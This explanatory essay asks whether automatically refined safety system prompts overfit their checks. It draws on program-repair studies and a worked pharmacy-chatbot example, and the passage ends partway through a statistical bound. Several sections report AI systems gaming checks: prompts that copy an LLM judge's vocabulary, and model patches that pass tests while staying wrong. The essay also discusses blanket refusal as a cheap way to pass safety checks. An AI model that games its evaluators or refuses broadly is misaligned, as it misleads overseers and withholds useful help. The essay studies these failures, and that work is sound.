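# Does automated prompt optimization for safety overfit to its feedback?

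## How a system prompt is refined against safety checks

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a deployed language model receives before any user message. It gives the assistant a name and a role, lists the tools it may call, sets the format of its answers, and states what it should refuse. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* describes the one used in its Claude apps. This prompt opens every conversation, supplies current information such as the list of Anthropic's products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises it from time to time.

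For *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 vendors. The prompts averaged about 5,600 words for chat assistants and 3,900 for coding agents. By a rough automatic count, 58% of the words dealt with tools and protocols and only about 5% with safety policy, although the safety share was about a third in five prompts that Anthropic itself published. The researchers call the system prompt the main control mechanism that product teams have.

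Developers could also change a model's behaviour by training it further, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, but editing the prompt is faster. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and validate their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff recognized the problem by the Sunday after the release and changed the system prompt that night. They began restoring the older model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Developers also edit the prompt when it is too late to change the training. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI discovered why its models used goblin metaphors so often, so developers added an instruction to the prompt of the company's coding tool, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

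Access and cost also favor changing the prompt over retraining the model. A company that rents a closed model over the internet cannot change its weights. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, tune system prompts so that coding models write fewer security holes. They say that retraining for security can damage a model's general coding ability, and their search for a better prompt cost about $150 per model. Because a prompt is text, a person can also read it, compare it with last week's version and restore the old one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, lists these advantages but notes that one misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of future answers, and that a readable instruction may still have effects that nobody reading it predicted.

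### The refinement loop

Developers long wrote system prompts by hand, relying on intuition, and many still do. In automated prompt optimization, a language model, called the optimizer model, rewrites the prompt. The target model is the model whose behaviour the prompt is meant to make safer, and the check is whatever marks its outputs safe or unsafe. The process starts from a seed prompt, often a sentence or two, and ends with a refined prompt.

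GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is a good example of the process because it is widely known and Einstein and colleagues ran it directly against a security check. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (*GEPA*, 2025) built it as a general-purpose optimizer and tested it on mathematics, question answering, instruction following and one task close to safety, in which a system must use an untrusted outside model without leaking a user's personal details. The algorithm needs a working set, whose results go to the optimizer model, and a selection set, used only to choose among candidate prompts. The experimenters then measure the result on a held-out set that the algorithm never uses. For the privacy task, the three sets held 111, 111 and 221 cases, respectively.

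1. The pool of candidates contains only the seed prompt. The target model runs with it on every case in the selection set, and the algorithm records a score for each case.
2. The algorithm picks one prompt from the pool as a parent and runs the target model with it on a small batch from the working set. Agrawal and colleagues used batches of three.
3. The check scores each output and, where it can, returns written feedback alongside the number: a compiler's error message, say, or the item of a rubric that the answer failed.
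4. The optimizer model reads the parent prompt, the inputs, the outputs with any reasoning, the scores and the feedback. It works out what in the prompt might have caused the failures and writes a new version.
5. The target model tries the same three cases with the new version. If the average score does not rise, the algorithm discards the rewrite. If it does rise, the rewrite joins the pool and gets a score on every case in the selection set.
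6. When the budget of runs is spent, the algorithm returns the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

The second half of GEPA's name comes from how it chooses a parent in step 2. For each case in the selection set, GEPA records which candidates reached the highest score. It drops any candidate that another one beats or matches on every case, then draws a parent at random from the rest, with better odds for prompts that lead on more cases. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive because it solves something that the others do not. A greedy rule, which always rewrites the prompt with the best overall score, tends to get stuck on one idea. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average improvement of 12.4 points with GEPA's rule and 6.1 points with the greedy one.

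Information about particular cases gets into the refined prompt by two routes. The optimizer model reads the working cases in full and can copy from them. It never reads the selection cases, but the algorithm uses them to pick the winning prompt, and when there are few cases, that prompt wins partly by luck. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) attributes the gap between its validation gain and its smaller held-out gain to this second route, selection on 24 tasks with a noisy judge, rather than to memorized content. The acceptance test in step 5 is even noisier because it uses only three cases, and a target model that samples its words at random can do better on a second attempt even if the prompt hasn't improved.

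The instructions given to the optimizer model also matter a good deal. GEPA's standard rewriting instruction tells it to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put that into the prompt, along with any generalizable strategy it notices. The first part makes sense for a question-answering system that needs facts, but for a safety prompt it comes close to asking the model to write down the test cases. The template in *SafeEvolve* (2026), written specifically for safety system prompts, gives the optimizer model summaries of failures grouped by type and examples of successful recoveries, but forbids it from adding benchmark-specific identifiers or hidden labels. The model must also keep the edit small, avoid broad refusal, and attach a note on how to undo the change.

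Refusal needs its own rule because a target model that declines everything would pass most safety checks. *MAS-Guard* (2026) handles the same problem with a numerical limit. In that study, an AI agent rewrites the prompts of safety filters to try to raise their accuracy, but the filters may flag at most 1% of harmless inputs. The agent is not allowed to change the code that computes the scores.

Some developers cannot run a loop like this because they have no case-by-case results to give it. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) studies optimization when each prompt yields only a single overall number, such as the rate of safety incidents among all users during a trial. The optimizer model, Llama 3.3 70B, receives only past prompts and their totals, while a much smaller target model, Llama 3.1 8B, does the tasks. The optimizer cannot copy details from cases it never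 receives, though it can still overfit to noise in the totals. The rest of the discussion concerns case-by-case feedback, where copying is possible.

### What each kind of check reports

The optimizer model's information about safety comes only from its own training and from the check, so the form of the check's verdict matters.

A test case pairs an input with a condition the output must meet. For code, the test runs the program and compares the result with the expected one. The optimizer model receives a pass or a fail, usually with an error message that locates the problem. Running a test takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but it covers only the behaviour its writer thought of. Einstein and colleagues use such tests to check that safer code still works. A language model wrote the tests, and the researchers inspected 50 of them by hand. They say the tests measure one facet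 of coding ability and do not examine the code exhaustively.

A static analyzer checks code without running it, looking for patterns known to be dangerous, such as a database query assembled from raw user input. The SecureForge experiments use Semgrep, an open-source analyzer. Each program scores +1 if it triggers no rules and −1 otherwise. The optimizer model also receives each weakness's standard catalogue label and line number. This is much more useful than the score alone, because a label such as "SQL injection" identifies a general class of mistake. But Semgrep only checks a fixed list of rules, so insecure code also scores +1 if no rule covers its weakness or if it avoids a rule's pattern without fixing the weakness.

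An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output, typically against a written rubric. It is often the only practical check for open-ended text, because no test or pattern can determine whether a reply about medication or self-harm was safe. It can also explain its grade, which gives the optimizer model more information than either of the other checks. But the judge interprets the rubric in its own way, and it may reward a familiar phrase or a cautious tone instead of actual safety. Wahi treats test suites and judges as versions of one problem, in which a complex aim is reduced to a narrow signal and optimization does harm where that signal omits or misrepresents part of the aim. The optimizer can exploit such a flaw without understanding it, just by keeping whatever scores well.

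### Three ways to overfit

A system prompt overfits when it does well on the evidence used to tune it, but that success does not carry over elsewhere. People use the word for at least three different failures in safety prompts, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

A refined prompt may contain rules that fit the particular examples the optimizer model saw. The most obvious sign is copied text. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) searched 19 returned prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmark examples and found some in three of them, although the optimizer had been told not to reuse the scenario of any example. That search would miss paraphrases. Fitting the examples is acceptable when no other cases matter. For instance, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to speed up a fixed list of graphics-processor programs, and they put every task into both the working and the selection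 set so that the search could "overfit" them. A safety prompt, however, is meant to work on cases beyond those examples.

A prompt may handle new cases from the same source well but fail when the language, the length of the conversation or the type of user changes. The SecureForge evaluation uses two test sets to distinguish this problem from overfitting to the individual working cases. One has 250 new coding requests, produced by the same pipeline as the working cases but from different starting examples, and the other has 203 requests from real sessions between programmers and coding agents. A prompt overfitted to the working cases should do badly on both sets, while one overfitted only to the pipeline's style should do badly only on the real requests.

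**The check's own errors.** Semgrep grades both of those test sets, so neither could expose a prompt that had taught the target model to write insecure code that Semgrep misses. In a production system that Wahi describes, a rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations that an LLM judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The rewrite had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Testing on new cases would not have helped, because the judge would have favored the same vocabulary there too. In another incident Wahi reports, corrupted labels led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules. Wahi concludes that fresh inputs and a fresh evaluator catch different failures, and that anyone reporting a test should state which of the two it supplies.

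### An invented example

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that might recommend a dose above the safe maximum. An LLM judge marks each reply safe or unsafe, and 30% of replies fail with the seed prompt (all figures here are made up). The developers refine the prompt on 40 cases until none fails. They then test it on 200 other questions from the same customer logs. Nobody used these questions to write or choose the prompt.

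| | 40 working cases | 200 fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 12 fail (30%) | 60 fail (30%) |
| Refined prompt | 0 fail (0%) | 14 fail (7%) |

Two numbers summarize the table. The generalization gap is the refined prompt's failure rate on held-out cases minus its failure rate on the working set: 7 − 0 = 7 points. The surviving gain is the seed prompt's held-out failure rate minus the refined prompt's: 30 − 7 = 23 points. Together they make up the 30-point improvement that the developers saw while tuning. (Agrawal and colleagues use "generalization gap" for the difference between selection-set and test-set scores, so their figures are not directly comparable with this one.)

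The pharmacy's prompt overfits, but it also helps. Its perfect score on 40 cases overstated its safety, and a company that relied on that score would be surprised by roughly one dangerous reply in every fourteen such questions. Part of the gap between the perfect score and the 7% failure rate on fresh cases may be luck, since a prompt with a true failure rate of 7%, fitted to nothing, would still get through 40 random cases without a failure about one time in eighteen. But failures on the 200 fresh cases fell from 60 to 14, and that drop of 23 percentage points is far too large to be luck.

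A pharmacist then audits the 186 fresh replies that the judge passed and finds that ten recommend an unsafe dose. Each of the ten opens with advice to consult a professional, which the judge scored as caution. The refined prompt's real failure count is therefore 24 in 200, or 12%. The pharmacist also finds two such replies among the seed prompt's 140 passes, which raises its failures to 62, or 31%. The gain shrinks from 23 percentage points to 19. For it to vanish, the judge would have to miss 46 more harmful replies from the refined prompt than from the seed prompt.

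The generalization gap might not change. If two of the 40 working replies have the same flaw, the refined prompt's real failure rate on them is 5%, and the audited gap is 12 − 5 = 7 points, as before. An error that the check makes equally often on old and new cases cancels out in the subtraction, so a small gap is not evidence that the check is sound. Because all 240 questions came from the same logs, the pharmacy also doesn't know how the prompt behaves in Spanish or twenty messages into a conversation.

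Engineers who study automatic program repair call a patch "plausible" if it passes every check it was built against, and "correct" only if it does what was intended on all relevant inputs. In these terms, the pharmacy's refined prompt is plausible and a large improvement, but not correct.

People's expectations of refined safety prompts depend mostly on which part of this example they think is typical. Some expect the prompts to overfit, because an optimizer that rewrites against a handful of visible failures will fix those failures first and match the developers' intent only by accident. Others expect them to generalize, because the optimizer writes short rules in plain language, and a rule that fixes one failure usually fixes many similar, untested ones. A third group thinks the check is the weak point, because a prompt can generalize perfectly to new cases and still repeat every mistake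 that the check rewards.

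## The case for expecting overfitting: what program repair found

Automated program repair tries to fix bugs without a programmer. The most common method takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and repeatedly changes the code until it passes them all. Automated prompt optimization refines a system prompt in much the same way. Software engineers have inspected the patches from repair tools for more than a decade, and they keep finding some that pass the tests but are still wrong. People who expect refined safety prompts to overfit can cite these findings as evidence.

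GenProg, the best known of the early tools, looks for code that runs during the failing tests. It deletes statements there or copies in statements from elsewhere in the same program. Edits that pass more tests are more likely to survive into the next round, where GenProg recombines and mutates them. RSRepair tries single edits at random, and AE searches without randomness. All three can insert only statements that already appear in the program.

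### Plausible and correct patches

A patch can be plausible, passing every test that the tool used to build it, without being correct.

A student exercise described by Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), shows the difference. The function has to return the median of three whole numbers. One student's version returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was the largest, and GenProg tried to repair it against six tests. These are the lines that one of its patches changed, with shorter variable names:

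```c
// before
if (a == b || a == c || (b < a && a < c) || (c < a && a < b)) return a;

// after
if (a == b || a == c || (c < a && a < b)) return a;
if (b < a) return c;
```

The new line returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. That gives the right answer for 2, 0, 1, the only one of the six tests in which the second number is smaller than the first. But for 6, 2, 8 the function now returns 8, while the student's version correctly returned 6. The student's version passed six of the seven tests that the instructor wrote separately, and the "repaired" version passes five.

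With a different random seed, GenProg produced a patch that returns the third number if none of the earlier conditions applies. This patch happens to be correct for every input. Both patches pass all six tests, so nothing in GenProg's search could favor the correct one.

Researchers differ a little on what counts as a correct patch. *ComPass* (2026) requires a patch to behave like the developer's intended fix. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) requires the program to behave as intended across the range of inputs it is meant for. It treats the developer's code as evidence of that behaviour, though some of the code's details may be incidental. This second standard is easier to apply to system prompts, which have no official fix to compare against.

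### Re-examining the early successes

In the first published results, GenProg's developers reported fixing 55 of 105 defects in real C programs, AE's developers reported fixing 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair's developers reported fixing all 24 they attempted. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked these patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They ran the patched programs on the original test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones, then analyzed each patch that passed to decide whether it fixed the defect. For every patch they rejected, they had a test case that exposed the fault.

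| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 55 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 54 | 3 |

Most of GenProg's failures came from faulty testing code, not overfitting. Of its 414 patches, 304 gave wrong output on the tests they had supposedly passed. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error, not the image it produced. For the PHP language, the patched interpreter also ran the grading script, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could register as a pass. These errors support the view that the check is the weak point.

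Of the 110 patches that gave the right output on every test, five were correct. The other 105 overfit to the tests.

Most of the plausible patches were also very simple. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 amounted to a single deletion, or to one added statement that makes the program skip what follows. Often, only one test exercised the faulty feature, and removing the feature made that test pass. One such patch impaired ordinary decompression in gzip, a file-compression program. Another removed a badly written overflow check from libtiff, which restored an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

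To find out how much the elaborate searches contributed, the researchers built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts an early return. Kali produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three. AE had the same totals, while GenProg produced plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two. Kali had at most about 1,700 edits to consider for any defect, while the other tools' search spaces seem to have contained tens of thousands. Its three correct patches were for defects that only required removing functionality.

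*Predicting Patch Correctness Based on the Similarity of Failing Test Cases* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example from a Java version of Kali. A defect in a charting library makes 22 tests fail. Kali's entire patch is `if (true) return;`, which makes the plotting code stop early in the situation that used to trigger the defect. All the tests then pass. In a system prompt, refusal is the counterpart of deleting code, since it removes the unsafe answer along with the useful one.

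Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed every wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of which passed the tests but were wrong. After they added tests for those too, it found none. One likely reason is that GenProg's space of possible edits contains hardly any correct patches. A later tool, SPR, could in principle reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could reach only three of those patches. Another likely reason is that most defects came with a single failing test, so partial progress toward a fix did not raise the score.

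The rerun shows that a stricter check can only reject bad candidates. The search still has to produce a good one, and GenProg's mostly couldn't. In prompt optimization, a model that writes English can propose a far richer set of candidates, so better checks should help it more than they helped GenProg.

### Grading patches with a second test suite

Qi and colleagues judged each patch by reading it. Smith and colleagues wanted a measurement that required no judgment, so they collected 998 buggy programs that students had submitted for six assignments in an introductory programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers made the other mainly by running a tool called KLEE on a model solution. KLEE analyzes a program and generates inputs that exercise its branches.

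GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) built patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers evaluated the patches on the held-out KLEE tests. By construction, every patch passed all of the instructor's tests. The median patch from each tool passed 75.0% of the KLEE tests, and the mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for RSRepair.

These programs are tiny, at 13 to 24 lines in the instructor's versions, and each suite has at most ten tests, so the percentages say little about large software. But the small scale let the researchers vary one thing at a time. Some of what they found bears directly on system prompts:

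- Patches built with only a quarter or half of the instructor's tests did worse on the held-out suite than patches built with all of them.
- When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were likelier to break held-out behaviour than to fix it.
- When the tools worked with the KLEE tests and the researchers graded on the instructor's, the patches generalized much worse. The person who wrote tests from the requirements had apparently captured the purpose of the program better than the tool that covered its branches.
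- Trimming GenProg's patches to their smallest working form did not reduce overfitting.
- The students overfitted as well. Their own fixes, which they wrote with feedback on how many of the instructor's tests passed, did not differ significantly from the tools' patches on the held-out suite.

The finding about programs that mostly work should worry anyone refining a safety prompt, because a deployed assistant usually handles most requests acceptably before optimization starts, so there is much more behavior to break than to fix. The result for students suggests that a developer who edits a system prompt by hand after looking at 40 failures can overfit too, so an automatically refined prompt should be compared with a hand-edited one rather than a perfect one.

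The two 2015 papers changed how the field measures success. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers had previously counted patches that passed the tests and seldom reported whether they were correct. Le, Thung and colleagues found that overfitting also affects the other main family of repair tools, semantics-based repair, which analyzes what the code means and synthesizes a replacement rather than guessing and testing.

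### Language models still overfit to tests

GenProg rearranged existing lines of code without any information about their purpose. A language model can read the bug report, and it writes the fix that the developers wanted much more often than GenProg did, though far from always.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) studied 449 real issues from Python projects. For each issue, an existing system used a language model to write a patch, and a second system used the same model to write a test from the issue description. The projects' own tests for the finished fix stayed hidden until the end. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the projects' own tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 did (33.0%).

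The researchers then ran a refinement loop on the 220 Claude patches that had failed the generated test. The model received the test, the error logs and the relevant code, and revised the patch (or occasionally the test) up to 15 times. Only 22 patches then passed the generated test, and 14 of those failed the real tests.

One example from Django, a web framework, began with a report that stored data appeared with the wrong quotation marks on an administrator's page. The generated test checked one small, well-formed record. The refined patch formatted that record correctly but replaced any value it could not format with the placeholder for an empty field. The real tests included such a value and required the page to display it.

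The difference between 14 in 22 and 50 in 229 doesn't show that refinement triples overfitting, because the 22 come from issues on which the first attempt had already failed. Those issues are probably harder, and some of their generated tests may be bad. A better measure is what refinement added overall. After refinement, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, and eight of those passed the real ones. But one of the eight had been right before refinement, and in two other cases refinement broke a patch that had been right, so the net gain was five. In the terms used for the pharmacy's prompt, the surviving gain was less than a quarter of the apparent one.

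If patches overfit because the model can read the test and write code to suit it, hiding the test should help. When Ahmed and colleagues withheld the test but kept the other diagnostic information, 18 patches passed and 13 of them were wrong. When they withheld everything except whether the test had passed, 14 patches passed and eight were wrong. With GPT-4o, the corresponding counts were 12 wrong out of 17 and 11 out of 16. These samples are too small to rank the conditions, but in each one more than half of the refined patches that passed were wrong.

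In a final experiment, the models received the real tests. Of the 223 Claude patches that passed them, 13 (5.8%) still broke other behaviour that the project's older tests covered. This rate is much lower than 21.8%, which suggests that poor tests cause much of the overfitting.

Other studies find the same pattern in other kinds of code. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) examined 31 GPT-4o patches that stopped an operating-system kernel from crashing. Ten followed the same logic as the developers' fix, seven changed the right functions without properly addressing the cause, and 14 only stopped the crash. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) catalogues language models' repair mistakes and classifies about 16% of them as overfitting patches.

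Models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o still have this problem. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 security-relevant bugs, each with an input that triggers the fault and a test that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. They found that newer models were better than older ones at stopping the fault but only marginally better at passing the developers' tests.

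In one of their examples, a patch behaves much like an over-cautious chatbot. PHP's `range()` function crashed on a certain mixture of input types, and the developers fixed it by correcting the type check. A more defensive patch throws an error whenever either input is not a string. This also stops the crash and passes all the older tests, but it rejects some mixtures that PHP deliberately allows, such as a number and a numeral in quotation marks.

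### Telling the model to generalize

A prompt developer might hope to solve this with an instruction like the ones in SafeEvolve's template. *Understanding Agent-Based Patching of Compiler Missed Optimizations* (Guan, Wang and Li, 2026) tested how much a general instruction of this kind helps in code.

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and speeds up the code by replacing slow patterns with faster equivalents. When it misses an opportunity, someone reports a specific example, and the developers write a rule for the whole family of similar cases. One report might concern code that replaces any number below 10 with 10 and then subtracts 10, which a single faster operation can do. A narrow patch would recognize only the number 10, while a good one would recognize any constant for which the replacement is valid.

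The researchers gave AI agents 43 such reports from LLVM, a widely used compiler project. They compared each patch with the developers' own by running the developers' hidden tests and by generating programs on which the two might differ. They then repeated the experiment with an added sentence telling the agents to handle more general patterns, not just the provided test cases.

| Model | Fixed the reported example | Covered everything the developers' tests required | Covered it when told to generalize |
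|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 | 18 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26 | 12 | 10 |

Even the strongest model missed part of the intended family in a quarter of the cases where it fixed the example. The instruction helped no model. Three models did worse with it, but their drops of two to four cases out of 43 could be due to chance, so the instruction may not be harmful.

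Examples worked somewhat better. Guan and colleagues gave the agents either similar past fixes, with a summary of how the developers had generalized each one, or general lessons drawn from 869 past changes. With the similar fixes, GPT-5.5 matched the developers' scope exactly in 22 cases instead of 18, and Kimi K2.5 covered it in 16 instead of 12. The agents seem to have struggled because they didn't know how broadly the developers wanted a rule to apply, and they couldn't learn that from an instruction to generalize. If the same holds for safety prompts, examples of how people broadened earlier rules would help an optimizer model more than a warning against narrow ones.

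### How much a better test can do

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result for repair. It studies programs that need repair because the software they depend on has changed, using 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. Many such changes are silent, meaning that the program runs without an error but returns a different result.

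In the main experiment, each repair was a combination of ready-made code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and count how many wrong ones a given check would approve. A check that used only typical inputs approved 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen by reading the release note for the change, reduced this to 6.5%, and the check rejected only about 1% of good repairs.

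The effect varied more when models wrote whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran without an error, the extra input cut approvals from 51.7% to 11.4% for the open model gpt-oss-20b. For GPT-5.6-luna, a commercial model that made few mistakes, it cut them only from 71.3% to 48.1%. That last figure comes from a handful of programs, but a stronger model's remaining errors would plausibly be harder to catch.

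So the amount of overfitting in automated search depends heavily on which inputs the check includes, and one well-chosen case can help more than many typical ones. However, Chen and colleagues used their extra input to screen finished repairs. If an optimizer works against an unusual case round after round, it can fit that case too.

After reviewing 33 studies and audits, Wu and colleagues built this distinction into a framework for judging claims of correctness. They ask researchers to record where the tests came from, what information the repair tool received from them, which behaviours they cover, who or what decided the expected answers, whether the tests ran properly, and how people settled disputed cases. Under their rules, a test counts as seen if its pass or fail result guided the search, even if the tool never read the test. This explains why hiding the test did not eliminate overfitting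 in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues. GEPA's selection set also counts as seen, because its scores determine which prompt wins. Only cases kept out of the whole process can serve as independent evidence.

### From patches to prompts

The argument that refined safety prompts will fail in the same way needs four premises:

1. The check covers only part of what the developers want.
2. The optimizer keeps rewriting the prompt to satisfy the check.
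3. Many of the prompts that would satisfy the check would fail on other inputs.
4. Nothing in the process reliably favors the prompts that would hold up.

If all four are true, a refined prompt will usually be plausible without being correct.

The check is clearly incomplete. Forty cases are a small sample of what people ask a pharmacy chatbot, and a static analyzer detects only what its rules cover. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) makes the strongest version of this point, arguing that overfitting follows from undecidability, the fact that no procedure can settle certain questions for every program. On this view, tests without a full specification are only a partial guide to correctness, so overfitting is a permanent limit of the problem. This may well be right, but it establishes only that overfitting is always possible. A prompt that fails on one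 unseen request in ten and one that fails on one in a million are both incorrect in this sense, though the difference would matter a great deal to a pharmacy.

Prompt optimizers also search for whatever satisfies the check. The parallel with repair is inexact, because many repair tools stop at the first patch that passes every test, while GEPA uses its full budget and returns the prompt with the best average score. Still, a longer search gives a flawed candidate more chances to be selected. Wu and colleagues cite work by Long and Rinard in which enlarging the space of possible patches led two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, to find fewer correct ones. The added candidates included many wrong patches that passed, and the tools often reached those before a correct one.

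The weakest premise is that many prompts that pass the check would fail elsewhere. In the same study, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude, but nobody can make the same count for all possible system prompts, and the ratio in code depends a lot on what proposes the candidates. Fewer than one in twenty of GenProg's plausible patches were correct, while almost four in five of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts that passed a generated test also passed the real tests. The benchmarks differ, so these figures don't measure progress precisely, but a proposer that understands the task clearly produces far fewer patches that pass by accident.

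That understanding is also the main reason to think something may favor the better prompts. An optimizer model has learned in training what an overdose is, so it can write a sensible rule about doses after seeing three failures. GenProg had no such knowledge. This is only partly reassuring, because the Claude model that was usually right on its first attempt was usually wrong when it revised a patch to get past a failing test.

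A system prompt also differs from a patch because a target model often gives different outputs for the same input, whereas a repaired program normally doesn't. A prompt can therefore pass a case by luck. Suppose that ten candidate prompts each fail 10% of the time and that the developers try each one once on 20 cases. Each prompt has about a 12% chance of a perfect score, and the chance that at least one of the ten gets one is 73%, although none is better than the others. Ordinary program repair has no real equivalent of this, so the comparison with code understates the risk. Running each case several times reduces the problem but requires more calls to the model. Randomness also means that almost any prompt will fail occasionally, so "correct" is too strict a standard, and it is more useful to measure how often a prompt fails.

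A prompt also acts on every input, whereas a patch does nothing when the program takes another path. GenProg's bad line in the median function runs only under certain conditions, and a programmer could write a condition so narrow that it affected a single test. A rule in a system prompt about the maximum dose of one painkiller may make the target model more careful about other drugs too, a kind of generalization that is rare in code. It may also make the model reluctant to discuss harmless vitamins. The record of program repair is therefore a poor guide to how narrow a refined prompt's benefits will be, but a better guide to the danger of side effects, which in a prompt could affect any input.

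Finally, the right answer is usually clearer in program repair than in safety. Qi and colleagues reported that the correct behaviour was clear for all the defects they examined, and the median of three numbers has only one correct value. Even in program repair, though, correctness is harder to judge for larger software. In one audit that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In another, 35 professional developers reviewed 189 patches, with five reviewers per patch, and all five agreed on only 118.

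Safety prompts are likely to be worse in this respect, because reasonable people disagree about how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about fasting or mentions self-harm. When the intended behaviour is vague, a critic can't always produce a decisive counterexample like the ones Qi and colleagues had for every bad patch. An apparent failure may be a defensible answer that the check's designer didn't anticipate. The pharmacy's prompt was an easy case, since a pharmacist can look up the maximum safe dose.

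## The case for expecting generalization: short rules in plain language

The comparison with program repair holds only if many of the prompts that satisfy a check would fail on other inputs. People who expect refined prompts to generalize think an optimizer will rarely write prompts that fail this way. If the pharmacy's optimizer model adds a rule about maximum doses after reading failures about one painkiller, the target model can apply that rule to drugs it doesn't name. A prompt that fixed only the 40 working cases would have to identify them, which would make it longer and odder.

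GEPA's prompts consist mostly of instructions rather than worked examples, according to Agrawal and colleagues. They compared GEPA with MIPROv2, which also adds solved examples to the prompt, and found that GEPA's scores dropped less between the selection set and the test set. The instructions also helped a model not used in the tuning. On the privacy task, a prompt tuned with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 78.6 to 90.1, while one tuned with GPT-4.1 mini itself raised it to 94.5. If the first prompt had relied mainly on quirks of Qwen3 8B, it would probably have helped GPT-4.1 mini much less.

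### How much a prompt can store

To overfit, a system has to store information about particular cases, and a prompt has far less room for this than a model's weights. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so any improvement had to come from memorizing. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could store more than 5 billion bits.

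Developers often train only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the measurement on adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* and found a capacity of 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a small test model. A very small adapter (550,000 parameters) for the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B stored about 1.2 million bits.

The more predictable a prompt's text is, the less information it carries. If a language model gives the next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one in eight, that token carries three bits. Fluent English is fairly predictable, and 2 nats per token is a reasonable assumption (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits). A 50-token prompt then carries about 144 bits and a 1,500-token prompt about 4,300. That small adapter carries nearly 300 times as much as the longer prompt.

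An experiment with image classifiers supports this argument. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Their search algorithm built a short text for each class of image, one token at a time, always adding the token that most improved accuracy on the training images. When the researchers replaced some training labels with random ones, accuracy fell on both the training images and new images. The prompts couldn't memorize the wrong labels, although ordinary neural networks can fit entirely random labels.

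But 144 bits is large compared with the pharmacy's working set. Its forty verdicts of safe or unsafe contain at most 40 bits, so even a short prompt might have room for them. The capacity argument is convincing only when there are many more cases than the prompt could describe individually.

### A bound on overfitting

Statistical learning theory makes this trade-off exact. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every possible prompt p at once:

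**true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √( (ln(1/P(p)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )**

- The observed failure rate is the share of the n cases that the prompt fails, and the true failure rate is the share it would fail over an unlimited supply of cases from the same source.
- n is the number of cases, which must be independent of one another.
- P(p) is the prior probability of the prompt, meaning the probability that a language model gives to its text before anyone looks at the cases. The more surprising the text, the larger ln(1/P(p)), which is its information content in nats.
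- δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With δ = 0.05, it holds at least 95% of the time.

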